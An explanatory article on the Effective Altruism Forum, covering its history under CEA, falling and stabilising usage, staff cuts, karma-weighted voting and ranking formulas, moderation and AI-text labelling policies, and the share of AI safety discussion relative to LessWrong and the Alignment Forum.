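# The Effective Altruism Forum as a venue for AI safety and governance debate

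## What is the Effective Altruism Forum, and who runs it?

The Effective Altruism Forum is a public website where people publish, comment on and vote on essays about how to do good. It is the main online forum of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good with limited resources. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a nonprofit, runs and funds the Forum. CEA began as an umbrella organisation for two older groups: Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a share of their income to charity, and 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers. The founders came up with the name "effective altruism" in the process, according to CEA's *About CEA*.

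Two related sites matter to the Forum's history. LessWrong is the discussion site of the rationalist community, people who share an interest in reasoning well, and much AI safety writing appears there. Its sister site, the Alignment Forum, restricts who may post and carries technical research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. The EA Forum is open to anyone with an account and covers topics ranging from global health to farm animals.

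The Forum came to discuss AI because the charity movement behind it never fixed its cause in advance. Members start by asking where an extra hour or pound would do the most good, so they compare causes as different as malaria nets, campaigns for caged hens and the prevention of future disasters. For someone who thinks advanced AI might kill or permanently disempower humanity, even a small reduction in that risk compares well with the other options. The movement also had institutional ties to research on such risks. In its early years, CEA set up the Global Priorities Project with the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that studied threats to human survival.

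### From group blog to LessWrong's software

Early members of the movement posted on a group blog between 2012 and 2014. According to the EA Forum's wiki entry, *Effective Altruism Forum*, the Forum opened in 2014 with posts from that blog as its first content, then relaunched in 2018 with a new codebase and a dedicated team. CEA built the new version, released that November, on LessWrong's open-source software, ForumMagnum. For several years the two sites ran the same code with different settings and separate development teams, so a tool written for one could work on the other.

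CEA wanted such a site to serve the mission it adopted in 2020, which was to build a community of students and professionals who act on EA principles, by "creating and sustaining high-quality discussion spaces". In *What are we doing about the EA Forum* (2025), Sarah Cheng, who later ran the Forum, wrote that she wanted discussions that would let people make intellectual progress together on the world's most pressing problems, and that she thought the Forum fell short.

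### Use before and after FTX

CEA reports that pageviews nearly doubled in 2020, time on the site doubled in 2021, and engagement grew about 2.9-fold in 2022. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest donors, and the Forum seems to have been the main place online where members argued about the collapse. Posts and comments both declined over the following year, according to *EA EDA*, a user's statistical analysis of the Forum in 2023.

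Monthly users peaked in November 2022 and were 35% lower two years later. Some of the users at the peak had come to read about the FTX scandal, so the 35% drop overstates the loss of ordinary readers. But the number kept falling throughout 2024, well over a year after FTX collapsed.

Hours of engagement seem to have fallen further. CEA counted 133,041 hours in the first half of 2023, nearly 40,000 of them on posts about the movement itself. The total works out to about 735 hours a day. A user commenting on Cheng's *EA Forum update (June 2025)* gave a figure of around 240 hours a day for the previous six months or so. If both figures measure the same activity, it fell by about two thirds.

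Since then use has levelled off. Li, McCurdy and colleagues (2026) report in *CEA is growing again* that 11,419 people logged in during 2025, compared with 11,318 in 2024. The number who read at least 20 posts and wrote a post or comment went from 1,809 to 1,798. These yearly totals can't be compared directly with the monthly figures, and they exclude people who read without logging in. The rest of CEA's work grew much faster. Attendance at EA Global, its main conference series, rose 28% in 2025.

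### A smaller team

The levelling-off came while CEA was moving staff away from the Forum. Its Online Team, which also produces a newsletter and a job and volunteering board, had eight people for about six months of 2023, according to *Sarah Cheng's Quick takes*. With six people, the team cost close to $1.6 million a year. It spent most, but never all, of its time on the Forum.

*Moving on from the EA Forum* (Cheng, 2026) gives the best staffing figures for the Forum alone. In this post, published on 27 July, Cheng announced that she had left CEA for 80,000 Hours. She estimates that the Forum team shrank from about 5 full-time equivalents to about 2 during the 2025 cuts, and then to a little over 1.5 in 2026. Her June 2025 update, written partway through the cuts, put the team at about 2.5 full-time equivalents, costing roughly $600,000 a year. That included one engineer, 0.75 for content,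 0.5 for running the team and 0.25 for design.

CEA as a whole was growing, but the Forum lost staff because CEA preferred to put them elsewhere. *Building sustainable momentum*, by CEA's chief executive, Zach Robinson, and his chief of staff, reports that core staff rose from 42 to 66 during 2025 and that the organisation spent $21.8 million on its operations.

Cheng counts the end of the decline among her team's achievements, and the team deserves credit for keeping the site's users with less than half the staff. But the team may not have caused the recovery. Cheng also writes that technical work had surprisingly little effect on engagement, even changes that seemed sure to help, such as matching how quickly the front page turned over to how often a person visited. If better features could not slow the decline, they probably did not end it either. It seems more likely that the readers who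 had come because of the events of 2022 had finished leaving.

Users have argued publicly over whether even the reduced budget was worth it. One divided the daily cost in mid-2025, about $1,480, by those 240 hours and got $6.17 per hour of engagement. He suspected that people would use the site far less if they had to pay that, and concluded that CEA should cut its spending further. Another user replied that willingness to pay is the wrong test, because the benefit goes to whoever the reader later helps. They valued the benefit of their own reading at $400 an hour or more. That estimate depends on two large guesses: that a career like theirs is worth at least $10 million to the world, and that the Forum had added at least a fifth to its value. The second user acknowledged that the estimate is also an average over four years, whereas a budget decision depends on what the last dollar buys.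 The Online Team had itself sketched *Three lower-cost options for running the EA Forum* as an exercise, but did not change its strategy as a result.

### Growth against quality

The staffing numbers reflected a disagreement about what the Forum is for. When Cheng became its interim head in August 2024, she concluded that the team had been working on the software to the detriment of the community. In January 2025 she set out a plan for the team to act more like community builders, finding and encouraging strong writers, running more events and spending less on features.

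Cheng's main argument for keeping a central site was that it creates common knowledge. People in a movement can coordinate better when they have read the same arguments and know that the others have too, and she thought local groups and conferences could hardly provide that. She also cited a 2022 survey of the movement in which 36% of highly engaged respondents named the online community, which includes more than the Forum, as an important factor in their getting involved. She argued that improving an existing space is easier than building a new one, but did not claim that the Forum would be the best choice if every rival platform started from scratch. She guessed, with low confidence, that the team was already too small to sustain the site's value.

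CEA's strategy for 2025 and 2026 put growth first. Li and colleagues argue that if more people put EA principles into practice, more careers and donations will go toward large problems, and that visible growth is a sign to others that EA is worth taking seriously. CEA aimed to increase the number of people at each level of involvement by 7.5 to 10%, and achieved increases of 20 to 25%. It says it also tracked quality and did not lower important standards to meet its targets.

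Cheng ran the Online Team under that strategy and is proud that the team met its goals, but in her farewell post she is uneasy about them. One reason is that, in her experience, "drama" attracts more engagement than anything else and produces the worst comment sections, so a team that chases engagement has a reason to welcome its worst threads. She mentions Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people aim at it, and says her own work came closer to that than she was comfortable with.

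Cheng faced a similar choice over moderation. She wanted to copy a LessWrong feature for rejecting weak submissions, which would certainly reduce the number of people posting in the short run and might or might not increase it later. She preferred a smaller, healthier community. She had also stopped trusting users to correct one another, and thought the hands-off management of 2021 no longer suited the site.

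Her broader objection is that growth serves only the half of effective altruism that puts ideas into practice. Concentrating on that half makes sense if the other half, working out how to do the most good, is healthy, and she was not convinced that it was. This is one manager's judgement, and she offers no measurements of comment quality to support it. But she had spent almost five years at CEA and was criticising targets that her own team had met, so her objection is hard to dismiss as an excuse. By 2026 the Forum's staff had largely stopped working towards growth, and Cheng expected CEA's strategy from 2027 to begin to cover the neglected half.

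Toby Tremlett, previously the team's content strategist, took over the Forum and its moderation in July 2026, while Rory Fenton became interim head of the Online Team. In a comment that autumn, Toby Tremlett agreed with a user that the Forum had been somewhat too focused on growth, and proposed a different goal, roughly "effectiveness for engaged EAs". He was still settling how to measure it, and had three kinds of evidence in mind:

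- the share of people in EA jobs who visit at least once a month, as a sign of relevance;
- the number of words in comments, adjusted for karma (the score that other users' votes produce) and leaving out AI-written text, as a loose sign of the quality of discussion;
- surveys that ask engaged members when a post has changed a career or donation decision.

The surveys come closest to measuring what he cares about, but they rely on people knowing what changed their minds. Word counts are the weakest of the three measures because they don't distinguish quarrels from reasoned arguments.

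Tremlett is thinking a decade ahead. He argues that a movement can grow quickly, and do a lot of good for a while, by placing people in good jobs within the causes it already favours. Its members then acquire commitments that make it hard, emotionally and often financially, to change direction. Organisations find it even harder because they are bound by their charitable purposes. Someone therefore has to keep producing new ideas and people willing to act on them, and Tremlett wants that to happen on the Forum. He says he does not know whether it has in the past, and guesses that more people join through in-person groups combined with the Forum than through the Forum alone. He was giving his own view, which CEA had not adopted as policy.

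His first visible step was a hand-picked "featured" homepage, which he introduced in *The Featured Page* on 28 July 2026, partly because he expected CEA's growth and AI-generated text to bring in many weaker posts. He had little capacity for more after that, because Cheng had left, another colleague was on maternity leave, and he had taken two months of unplanned leave himself. When he wrote his comment, the Forum's staff was Tremlett and one developer.

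### The move to a new codebase

That shortage of engineers is also why CEA is rebuilding the site. In June 2026, when the Forum had less than one full-time engineer, *EA Forum Update* (Etherington, 2026) described the old code as slow to change and expensive to host, with server crashes that often took a long time to fix. CEA wanted a site that could keep running whether or not its staffing recovered.

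The Forum and LessWrong had in any case stopped sharing code. A year earlier, LessWrong had converted the existing code to NextJS, a widely used framework for building websites, using very large AI-generated changes. CEA chose the same framework but decided to write a new codebase from scratch, which can replace the old one page by page.

The first release, on 29 June 2026, covered the home page, the page that displays a post, and a few minor pages such as the cookie policy. These account for a little over 80% of traffic. CEA expected the rest to take another 12 to 18 months, until mid to late 2027. It also changed hosting companies, and estimates that the whole project will eventually save between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands of dollars a year. That is small compared with staff costs in the hundreds of thousands, so saving engineers' time is the stronger argument for the move.

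Running two systems side by side caused some problems at first. Users reported that comments appeared in the wrong order, which the team fixed. They also reported that the settings for seeing less of certain topics had disappeared on phones. One user could no longer copy a post to LessWrong with the Forum's built-in tool, apparently because the new site was intercepting requests that only the old one could handle.

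It is unclear how many more pages have moved since June. The developers have added features since then, including the featured homepage and multiple-choice polls in comments. The original timetable already assumed that the engineers would spend part of their time on other work. Only one developer was left by the autumn, so the later end of CEA's range looks more realistic.

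## How do votes and moderators decide what gets read?

Because its staff is small, the Forum leaves most of the sorting of posts to readers. Moderators check each newcomer, and votes then largely determine how long a post stays visible. Staff have added to this system several times since 2023, mostly because they doubted that votes alone would bring the most useful writing to the top.

### Getting onto the Frontpage

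A new user's first post stays off the Frontpage, the main list of posts, until a moderator has looked at it. Tremlett and Francis (2026) write in *EA Forum LLM-use policy* that most posts that aren't spam then go to the Frontpage, while a minority go to "personal blog". Readers can find personal blog posts on the author's profile, on topic pages and in the full list of posts, but won't see them on the Frontpage unless they change their settings. Moderators can also ban the user, which they do mostly for obvious spam. After a user passes this check, their later posts go straight to the Frontpage by default.

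Moderators can move posts from the Frontpage to personal blog. Under Lizka Vaintrob's *Guide to norms on the Forum*, posts for or against a political candidate go to personal blog, as do neutral questions about what people think of a candidate, since the answers would amount to campaigning. A post about policy can stay on the Frontpage if it bears directly on one of the movement's main causes. An argument for regulating AI is therefore eligible for the Frontpage, but an endorsement of a candidate who supports the same regulation is not. In the year to mid-2026, moderators also began sending more low-quality and off-topic posts to personal blog.

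The basic rules are to be kind, stay on topic and be honest. Moderators may delete harassment, deliberate deception or needless rudeness, and may suspend the person responsible. Users can appeal through a form. According to the guide, someone outside the moderation team will review every appeal, though the formal process was unfinished when staff last updated the page.

### What a vote is worth

Readers can vote a post or comment up or down with a click, or hold the button to cast a strong vote. The item's karma is the total of the upvotes minus the downvotes, after the software has weighted each vote by the voter's own karma. That in turn is the sum of the karma on everything the voter has written. EA Forum's *Vote strength* gives the full scale:

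| Voter's karma, at least | Ordinary vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 250 | 1 | 4 |
| 500 | 1 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 2,500 | 2 | 7 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 2 | 11 |
| 75,000 | 2 | 12 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 175,000 | 2 | 14 |
| 250,000 | 2 | 15 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

The lower rows matter most in practice. In an older discussion, *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum*, one user noted that nobody on the Forum had yet reached 25,000 karma, so no strong vote was worth more than 9 points. The weights date from the Forum's 2018 relaunch. In *Getting a feel for changes of karma and controversy*, a user recalls that every vote before then counted for one point and that, as far as they knew, the Forum never re-weighted the old votes. Scores from before and after the change are therefore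 hard to compare.

Votes on the Forum count for more when they come from users with more karma, and strong votes count for more than ordinary ones. If twenty people with less than 1,000 karma each give post A an ordinary upvote, it gets 20 points, leaving aside the author's own vote. If three people with just over 10,000 karma each give post B a strong upvote, it gets 27 points on the same basis. Ordinary upvotes from those three people would give B 6 points.

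Comments also have a separate agreement vote, a feature LessWrong developed first. It lets a reader upvote a comment as useful while marking disagreement with it. Agreement votes don't affect the author's karma or the order of comments. They can also be ordinary or strong, and some users have asked the staff to drop the strong version because its meaning is unclear when the question is simply whether one agrees.

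Posts have only the karma vote, so Lizka's guide asks people not to use it to show agreement. A strong upvote is for something that many more people would benefit from reading. Moderators can't do much to enforce these guidelines, but they say they will almost certainly ban anyone who votes from several accounts or mass-downvotes a user's posts. Votes are normally private even from administrators, who look up the records only when they suspect this sort of abuse.

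### How a post sinks

New posts start near the top of the Frontpage and slide down it, and karma slows the slide. LessWrong, whose software the Forum shared for years, explains in its FAQ that it ranks posts with the formula from Hacker News, a technology discussion site. amix (2013), in *Hacker's news ranking algorithm*, writes it as:

score = (P − 1) / (T + 2)^G

P is the post's points, T is its age in hours, and G, called gravity, sets how fast the post falls in the ranking as it ages. Subtracting one point removes the submitter's own vote. Hacker News sets G to 1.8 by default. The code in *Inside the news.yc ranking formula* (2009) also raises the votes to a power below one, so each vote adds less than the one before.

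The 20 and 27 points in the example exclude the authors' own votes. With the simpler version and G at 1.8, post A scores about 0.057 when it is a day old, and post B scores about 0.077. B's seven extra points offset roughly five hours of age, since B drops to A's 24-hour score at about 29 hours. A two-hour-old post with only 5 points from readers scores 0.41 and ranks well above both. The Forum's constants may differ from these, but B ranks above A at equal ages whatever the value of G.

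Forum staff also announced a trial in *Update on the home page algorithm* that adjusted how quickly posts moved down the home page for a third of users, based on how often they visited. Daily visitors saw much the same list as before, while occasional visitors saw one that gave more weight to karma and less to newness, so that they wouldn't miss a strong post from the previous week. Logged-in readers can also follow a topic, which adds the equivalent of 25 karma to its posts in their own list, or hide a topic, which removes its posts.

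### Do weighted votes entrench insiders?

*Revisiting the karma system* sets out the usual objection to giving users with more karma heavier votes. These users tend to be the most active, and are probably also the most committed to what the movement already believes. Their heavier votes bring even more attention to their favourite ideas, which would get plenty anyway. *Doing EA Better*, a January 2023 critique of the movement, links to that argument.

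Howard (2025), in *Poll*, added that the process reinforces itself because people who hold popular views earn karma, which gives them more power to reward those views. Bob Jacobs, a user who has largely left the Forum, replied that tying voting power to karma also gives people a reason to downvote an opponent's unrelated posts, because that reduces the opponent's voting power. He said this had happened to him after he argued against claims about race and genetics. The ban on mass downvoting covers the most obvious cases, but moderators are unlikely to notice someone who does it a few votes at a time.

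Tremlett defended the weights in the same thread, saying that they help make moderation sustainable, that he usually agrees when voters push a post below zero, and that people with a lot of karma generally have good taste in posts. Another user, titotal, doubted the first point because volunteers moderate a forum about Excel that is roughly three times as active. But an Excel forum has no equivalent of the FTX collapse, which brought a sudden crowd of angry newcomers.

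Each additional point of voting power also soon takes much more karma to earn. Going from a 6-point strong vote to a 7-point one takes 1,500 more karma, and going from 15 to 16 takes 250,000. One defender of the system assumed that each step has half as many users as the one below and calculated that the average strong vote would be worth 2 points, or 3 if high-karma users were more active in proportion to their voting power.

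Whatever the average, a few strong votes can decide the score of a comment that only a dozen people vote on. In Howard's thread, a user called Jason gave the example of nine people with more than 1,000 karma each who give a comment ordinary upvotes, worth 18 points in all, while three others cast strong downvotes of 9, 8 and 7. The comment ends at −6, although three quarters of the voters upvoted it. The nine could have cast strong upvotes too, but they had no way of knowing that they needed to.

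Jason blamed this less on the weights than on letting people decide how often to cast strong votes. Somebody with 100 karma who always votes strongly adds 3 points per vote, more than a veteran who always casts ordinary votes. He suggested counting at most a third of the votes on each side as strong when the software decides whether to hide something. The three downvotes would then total 13 points, and the comment's score would be +5.

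There is some evidence that dissent survives. Abraham Rowe, who has posted unpopular views himself, said that he regularly sees controversial posts change people's minds without dropping out of view. Another user pointed out that Oliver Habryka, who leads LessWrong and is one of CEA's harshest critics, had the second-highest karma on the site. Jacobs countered this sort of testimony by arguing that people whom the voting system drives away don't stay to answer polls about it. The movement's Reddit page gives everyone an equal vote. One user found the discussion there worse, but the page also has fewer committed members, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the votes.

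Some weighting seems justified, if only because it makes fake accounts less useful. The case for the present gap in voting power between newcomers and veterans is weaker. Jason asked for evidence that steep weights give better results than mild ones, and nobody supplied any. Several people who broadly support the system wanted a smaller gap, including Nick Laing, whose strong vote was worth 8. CEA could settle part of this by recalculating old scores with equal votes to see which posts would have risen.

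### Why community posts have their own section

Karma also partly measures the size of a post's audience, and making votes equal would not change that. Most votes are upvotes, so a post that everyone can follow gets more of them than an excellent post for a few specialists. Posts about the movement itself benefit most, because it is the one subject that people working on malaria, farm animals and AI have in common. The ten highest-karma posts of 2022 were all about the community, although such posts received less than a third of that year's karma. Their high scores kept them on the Frontpage longer, where they got still more votes.

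Staff worried that newcomers would conclude from the top posts that the movement mostly discussed itself, and that writers would learn to prefer easy subjects. By default, the ranking software already discounted the karma of community posts by up to half. In early 2023, for a trial of about a month, the team moved these posts from the main list to a separate Community section on the same page.

Readers' responses were overwhelmingly positive. The change doesn't seem to have buried necessary arguments about FTX or the treatment of women in the movement, though many people, including some staff, had feared it would. Engagement with community posts did not fall significantly relative to other posts, and community posts remained among the most viewed on the site. A discussion of a critical article in *TIME* reached 159 comments. The team kept the section and soon collapsed it by default, so readers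 had to click to open it.

The trial was a weak experiment. Everyone got the new layout at once, so there was no comparison group, and the staff later wished they had written down predictions. One commenter asked what had improved if people were still reading and arguing about the community as much as before. Perhaps they now did so by choice, whereas earlier the Frontpage had drawn them in, but the team's figures can't distinguish between the two.

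Criticism of the movement often counts as a community post, so a rule that makes community posts less visible affects critics more than most. The team considered exempting updates from organisations but decided against it, because an organisation's announcement would then have appeared in the main list while criticism of the same organisation would not.

All this fits Cheng's complaint about drama. The section makes other subjects more likely to be seen, but people who want a quarrel still find one.

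### Text written by AI

Cheng also worries that the community no longer corrects itself. AI-written posts gave moderators a specific reason for this worry, because readers can't vote sensibly on a post until they have spent time on it. Tremlett and Francis describe posts that look careful and well organised but contain only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas, padded with repetition.

The earlier rules, in Lizka's guide, allowed people to write with AI under their own names and required only that automated accounts label themselves as bots. From 7 May 2026, authors had to state at the top of a post if it contained AI-written text. Those who had used AI only for research or feedback did not have to disclose it.

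The rule that authors must disclose their use of AI lasted eight weeks. Some authors added needless notices about using AI for research or copy-editing, while others posted low-effort AI text and claimed in the notice that they had edited it substantially. Moderators had been checking doubtful cases with Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text an AI wrote, and found it "remarkably accurate". On 3 July they dropped the disclosure rule and let Pangram label new posts instead. A post gets either no label or one of "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" and "~Entirely AI Written".

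With bands, the moderators don't have to rely on an exact score. They also set the thresholds to let some posts with a little AI text go unlabelled, which makes it less likely that a human writer will be labelled by mistake. Authors can see the result on a saved draft before they publish, and can ask a moderator to review it. The moderators have not published error rates, so their confidence in Pangram is hard to check. Comments and quick takes (short, informal posts) are not labelled, but staff still ask people to disclose AI writing in them.

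The moderators label AI-written text and let people decide whether to read it, but move the worst of it to personal blog. They call this a "liberal" option. They rejected a ban because AI helps some writers greatly in getting their ideas across, especially in a second language, and some readers don't mind the result. They also rejected leaving everything to votes, which they thought would waste too much of readers' time. The policy is stricter in practice than "liberal" suggests, because they expect nearly all wholly AI-written posts to be poor or off topic. If someone posts an AI's unedited expansion of a few bullet points and the result is bad, the moderators move it to personal blog. They ban people who use AI to mass-produce clever replies for reputation. LessWrong goes further and requires authors to put AI text inside marked sections of the post.

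Users disagreed about what the label is for. Nick Laing wanted to know whose words he was reading, even if the argument was good. He values the Forum as a place where people talk to one another, and finds AI prose dull and all alike. He said votes can deal with a bad argument but don't show whether a person wrote it. Brad West objected that someone can copy an AI's mistaken research into their own words and need no label, while someone who checks every claim and revises an AI draft many times gets one. Dawn Drescher compared writing with AI to ghostwriting, which busy senior researchers already use.

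West is right about quality. Pangram looks at the wording, so it can't detect copied errors in a human's prose. But Laing wasn't asking for a measure of quality, and a label on the wording is right for his purpose. It is harder to say whether the label puts readers off good work. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another user, worried that authors might avoid AI even where it would improve a post, to escape the label. Tremlett replied that he had partly meant to slightly discourage AI drafting, and that he expected such cases to be rare.

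### The featured page

Labels and the personal blog category are used to handle weak posts. Tremlett wanted the featured page to highlight the best ones, and judged that choosing these would take less work than removing everything bad or mediocre. Readers can switch between this page and the old Frontpage, now titled "New & Upvoted", and the site remembers their last choice.

According to *The Featured Page*, a post must be engaging, clear and honest. It must also offer an argument or information that could change how an impartial altruist uses money or time, and engage with the movement's way of thinking, though the author needn't accept it. Tremlett expects more and more writing about AI to fail that last condition, for instance by ignoring how many people a problem affects.

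Nearly every post above 100 karma goes onto the page automatically, to limit the effect of moderators' blind spots. A moderator has to add posts by hand if they are tagged as community, announcements, organisation updates or opportunities to take action. Tremlett leaves out most of these, along with urgent appeals that will soon be out of date. He guessed that criticism of CEA would usually count as a community matter and stay off the page, unless it argued for something like funding a rival organisation. This rule is awkward because a CEA employee controls the page, and Tremlett invited users to challenge it.

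Laing tested the criteria on five posts he admired. Tremlett would have featured three of them: one about which causes deserve priority, and two about putting global health and air-disinfection ideas into practice. He would have passed over a motivational essay and *Effective Altruism is a Question (not an ideology)*, the latter because he couldn't see how it would redirect any resources. That post would have got in anyway because of its karma.

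Some users feared that the page would make popular posts even more popular. One argued that good posts with few votes would now get even fewer readers, and that the likely result was an echo chamber. Toby Tremlett later answered a similar worry by pointing to a niche post he had featured that would otherwise have got little karma and dropped out of sight. At launch, he estimated that moderators would add about six posts a week and the karma rule about two. If he is right, the page mostly promotes what one or two people at CEA consider important, and popularity plays a smaller part. A post they overlook needs 100 karma to get on the page, from readers who may no longer be looking at the list where it appears.

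At the launch, Tremlett said his team would compare time spent on featured posts with time spent on others. After the trial period, he decided to keep the page, citing his team's data, and began asking for ideas for a second version. The page is meant to change people's decisions, and it will take longer to find out whether the posts do that.

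## How much of the Forum is about AI, and how does it share that debate with LessWrong?

AI safety was the most common topic on the Forum from March 2023 until at least the end of that year, and it probably still is. Nobody seems to have published a count of posts by topic for 2025 or 2026, so AI safety's current share is uncertain. LessWrong and the Alignment Forum host most of the technical work in the online debate about AI safety and much of the rest.

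### Counting posts by topic

Users who have tried to measure the Forum's interests have mostly counted tags, the topic labels on posts. In an early count, one user grouped the tags into broad categories and found that the mix of causes had barely changed since 2016, even though the Forum had grown enormously. AI, animal welfare and catastrophic risks each had roughly the same number of posts, while global development had about half as many. Interest in AI was rising slightly. A commenter pointed out that the result depended on how the user defined the categories. The user had put nuclear war under "catastrophic risks", for example, but it could as easily have gone under long-term risks.

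The user who wrote *EA EDA* had earlier counted posts from September 2014 to June 2023. That count put the start of the rise in AI posts at around autumn 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. For *EA EDA* itself, the user downloaded the Forum's posts on 6 May 2024, kept those from 2023 along with that year's comments on them, and ranked the tags in three ways:

| Topic in 2023 | Rank by posts | Rank by comments | Rank by karma of posts |
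|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1st | 3rd | 3rd |
| Building effective altruism | 2nd | 2nd | 1st |
| Community | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

In March, AI safety became the topic with the most posts. The user thought the likely causes were the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 and an open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling for a pause in training more powerful systems. Over the whole year, posts about the movement itself still drew more comments and karma. Some of that lead came from January and February, when people were still arguing about FTX and the scandals that followed it.

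The count leaves out anything users had deleted by May 2024. Most posts have several tags, so a post about jobs at an AI safety organisation may count towards both AI and careers. AI does not seem to have displaced other causes in 2023. Animal welfare rose from 7.9% of posts to 13.9% over the year, and global health and development from 9.9% to 14.7%, though the December giving season may explain part of both increases. The topics that lost share were those about the effective altruism movement itself.

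The evidence for later years is looser. In 2025 Matt Brooks and two colleagues downloaded the Forum's posts and comments from 2024 and 2025, but their write-up doesn't give each topic's share. It includes machine-written summaries of each month from January to August 2025, all of which feature AI prominently. But a language model asked for the mood of a month will tend to pick out whatever is most dramatic, and some details suggest that other topics also drew attention. The biggest philosophical argument in June was about whether morality is objective, and the highest-rated post in August was about the welfare of frogs.

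In July, "nematode" was a more popular keyword than "existential risk". Brooks thought people concerned with animal suffering were becoming more vocal as the movement turned towards AI. But much of the result may be due to one of them, Vasco Grilo, who had written 1,134 comments and often discussed soil animals.

### What newcomers see and what members believe

In late 2025 a new user called Andreu, who had found the Forum through a workshop, asked why AI took up so much of it. His question, *Is EA half AI*, included a screenshot of the Frontpage in which at least 6 of the 11 threads were about AI. He had expected the movement to have about ten areas of interest.

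The 11 threads in the screenshot are too few to establish AI's share of the Forum. Even if they were a random sample, they would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about a quarter to four fifths. They also weren't random, because the Frontpage favours recent posts with high karma, so AI's share there could be larger or smaller than its share of all posts. Readers can choose to see less of a topic, but *Follow and filter topics* notes that many people don't use this feature, so the default list matters a good deal.

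A user called Yarrow replied that members' priorities were more evenly split, writing that 31% of people in the movement put AI risk first in a 2024 survey and 29% put global poverty and health first. But *EA Survey 2024* (Pedersen and Moss, 2025), which reports the results of that year's survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, gives 35% for AI risks and 30% for global health and poverty. Yarrow may have been using the previous survey, from late 2022, whose results Elsey and Moss (2024) published in *EA Survey* in May 2024.

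The 35% and 30% are the shares of respondents who gave each cause the top rating, not the shares who ranked it first. About 1,850 respondents rated each cause separately on a five-point scale from "not any resources" to "top priority", and could give several causes the top rating. Animal welfare got it from 21%, biosecurity from 15% and mental health from 5%. With AI and global health, these five shares alone add up to 106%. About 70% rated AI risks as a top or near-top priority, and about as many said the same of global health and poverty.

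Questions about how to divide resources come closer to what Andreu wanted to know. Elsey and Moss report a smaller survey of about 600 people, from the winter of 2023–24, in which the average respondent would have given 23.2% of the movement's resources to AI risks and 29.7% to global health and development. By that measure, AI's share was well under half. The answer may have shifted since, but the 2024 survey seems to be the latest of the main series. A reader of Ballan's summary for Rethink Priorities, *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, asked why there had been no survey in 2025.

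Members more involved in the movement care more about AI. In the 2024 survey, highly engaged respondents gave 38.9% of resources to longtermist causes, which include AI and other catastrophic risks, and 29.6% to causes that help people in the near term. Less engaged respondents gave 29.7% and 45.8%. People who write on the Forum are probably more engaged than the average respondent, so their posts would likely lean towards AI even if online discussion itself did not favour the subject.

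Members' own donations followed a different pattern, at least in 2020. Yarrow cited a survey from that year in which 62% of respondents said they gave to global health and development charities, and 18% to AI and other long-term causes, even though nearly equal numbers named global poverty and AI as their top cause. Yarrow's explanation was that donors can easily find good charities that fight poverty, but it is much less clear where to give to reduce the risk from AI.

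### Why online discussion favours AI

*EA EDA* suggests that the Forum has a mild case of "bikeshedding", or spending the most time on topics everyone can have an opinion about. Few readers can interpret the effect size in a trial of a nutrition programme, but anyone can argue about AI from first principles. David, one of the people who answered Andreu, said that AI is more fun to argue about than poverty or animal welfare, and that most of the movement's leaders have long thought it the most important cause.

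Where organisations publish also affects the counts. Groups working on global development often put their reports on their own websites, and a long cost-effectiveness study gives most readers little to reply to. News about AI regularly prompts new posts, as the release of GPT-5 did in August 2025. Cheng's complaint that drama attracts the most engagement is another reason not to treat activity as a measure of what people think is important.

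But the counts can also understate the movement's interest in AI, because many specialists discuss their work elsewhere. Nobody has measured either effect, so the Forum's tags are not a reliable guide to the movement's priorities.

Newcomers' impressions of the Forum matter, whatever the reason for the amount of AI content. Someone replying to Andreu imagined a person who hears about several causes at an introductory workshop, then visits the Forum and wonders whether they have landed on the Alignment Forum by mistake. The commenter wrote that this might feel "a bit like bait and switch". Another user said that nobody intended this and that many members had objected to the movement's turn towards AI.

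### Which AI writing goes where

A regular reader could probably tell the sites apart. The Alignment Forum is for technical research, such as experiments on how to train or inspect models and mathematical work on how an ideal agent would make decisions. Its posts also appear on LessWrong, where anyone with an account can comment. LessWrong also has technical work by people who can't post on the Alignment Forum, as well as forecasts, arguments about how AI might go wrong and essays on reasoning.

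LessWrong has also struggled with the volume of AI writing, which its team addressed in *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days*. The team put together a short collection of the site's older essays that a newcomer could read in a weekend to learn its culture, because the full set of roughly 400 seemed too much to ask.

The EA Forum gets more of the writing about what to do with money, time and political influence than LessWrong does. Its readers include people who are still choosing between AI and other causes, and staff have tried to keep it useful to them. In *What are we doing about the EA Forum*, Cheng set out a plan for discussions that guide action and for enough accessible writing that non-experts don't feel alienated. Tremlett listed job adverts, updates from organisations and requests for help with new projects among the Forum's uses in *The Featured Page*. He thought one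 of its most valuable functions was hosting conversations that could change where the community's funding and talent go.

Most of these readers can act on an argument that AI policy needs more advocates, or on an appeal from a group about to run out of money, but not on a new method for inspecting a neural network. Brooks's summaries for 2025 describe several posts they could act on. In May, a series argued that the community had done too much policy research and left a backlog of "orphaned policies" with nobody to promote them. Several AI safety organisations, some close to shutting down, also asked for funding that month. In July, research training programmes invited applications while users debated whether the movement still lacked talent, given reports of more than 1,000 applicants for a single job.

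Only the Alignment Forum enforces its part of this division, by restricting who can post. Authors choose between LessWrong and the EA Forum by audience, and often post on both. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), which appeared on both, estimated that the number of people working full time on AI safety had grown from about 400 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025. The estimate is useful for planning a career or a grant, and the post scored higher on the EA Forum, where it received 77 karma and 13 comments, than on LessWrong, where it received 30 karma and 14 comments. A reader who followed only one thread would have missed about half of the comments.

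### How cross-posting works

The Forum's post editor has a "Crosspost to LessWrong" option. Once the author links the two accounts by logging in to LessWrong from the Forum, the software publishes the same text on both sites. Each site keeps its own votes and comments. Authors can also paste a post into the other site by hand, but then they must correct each copy separately.

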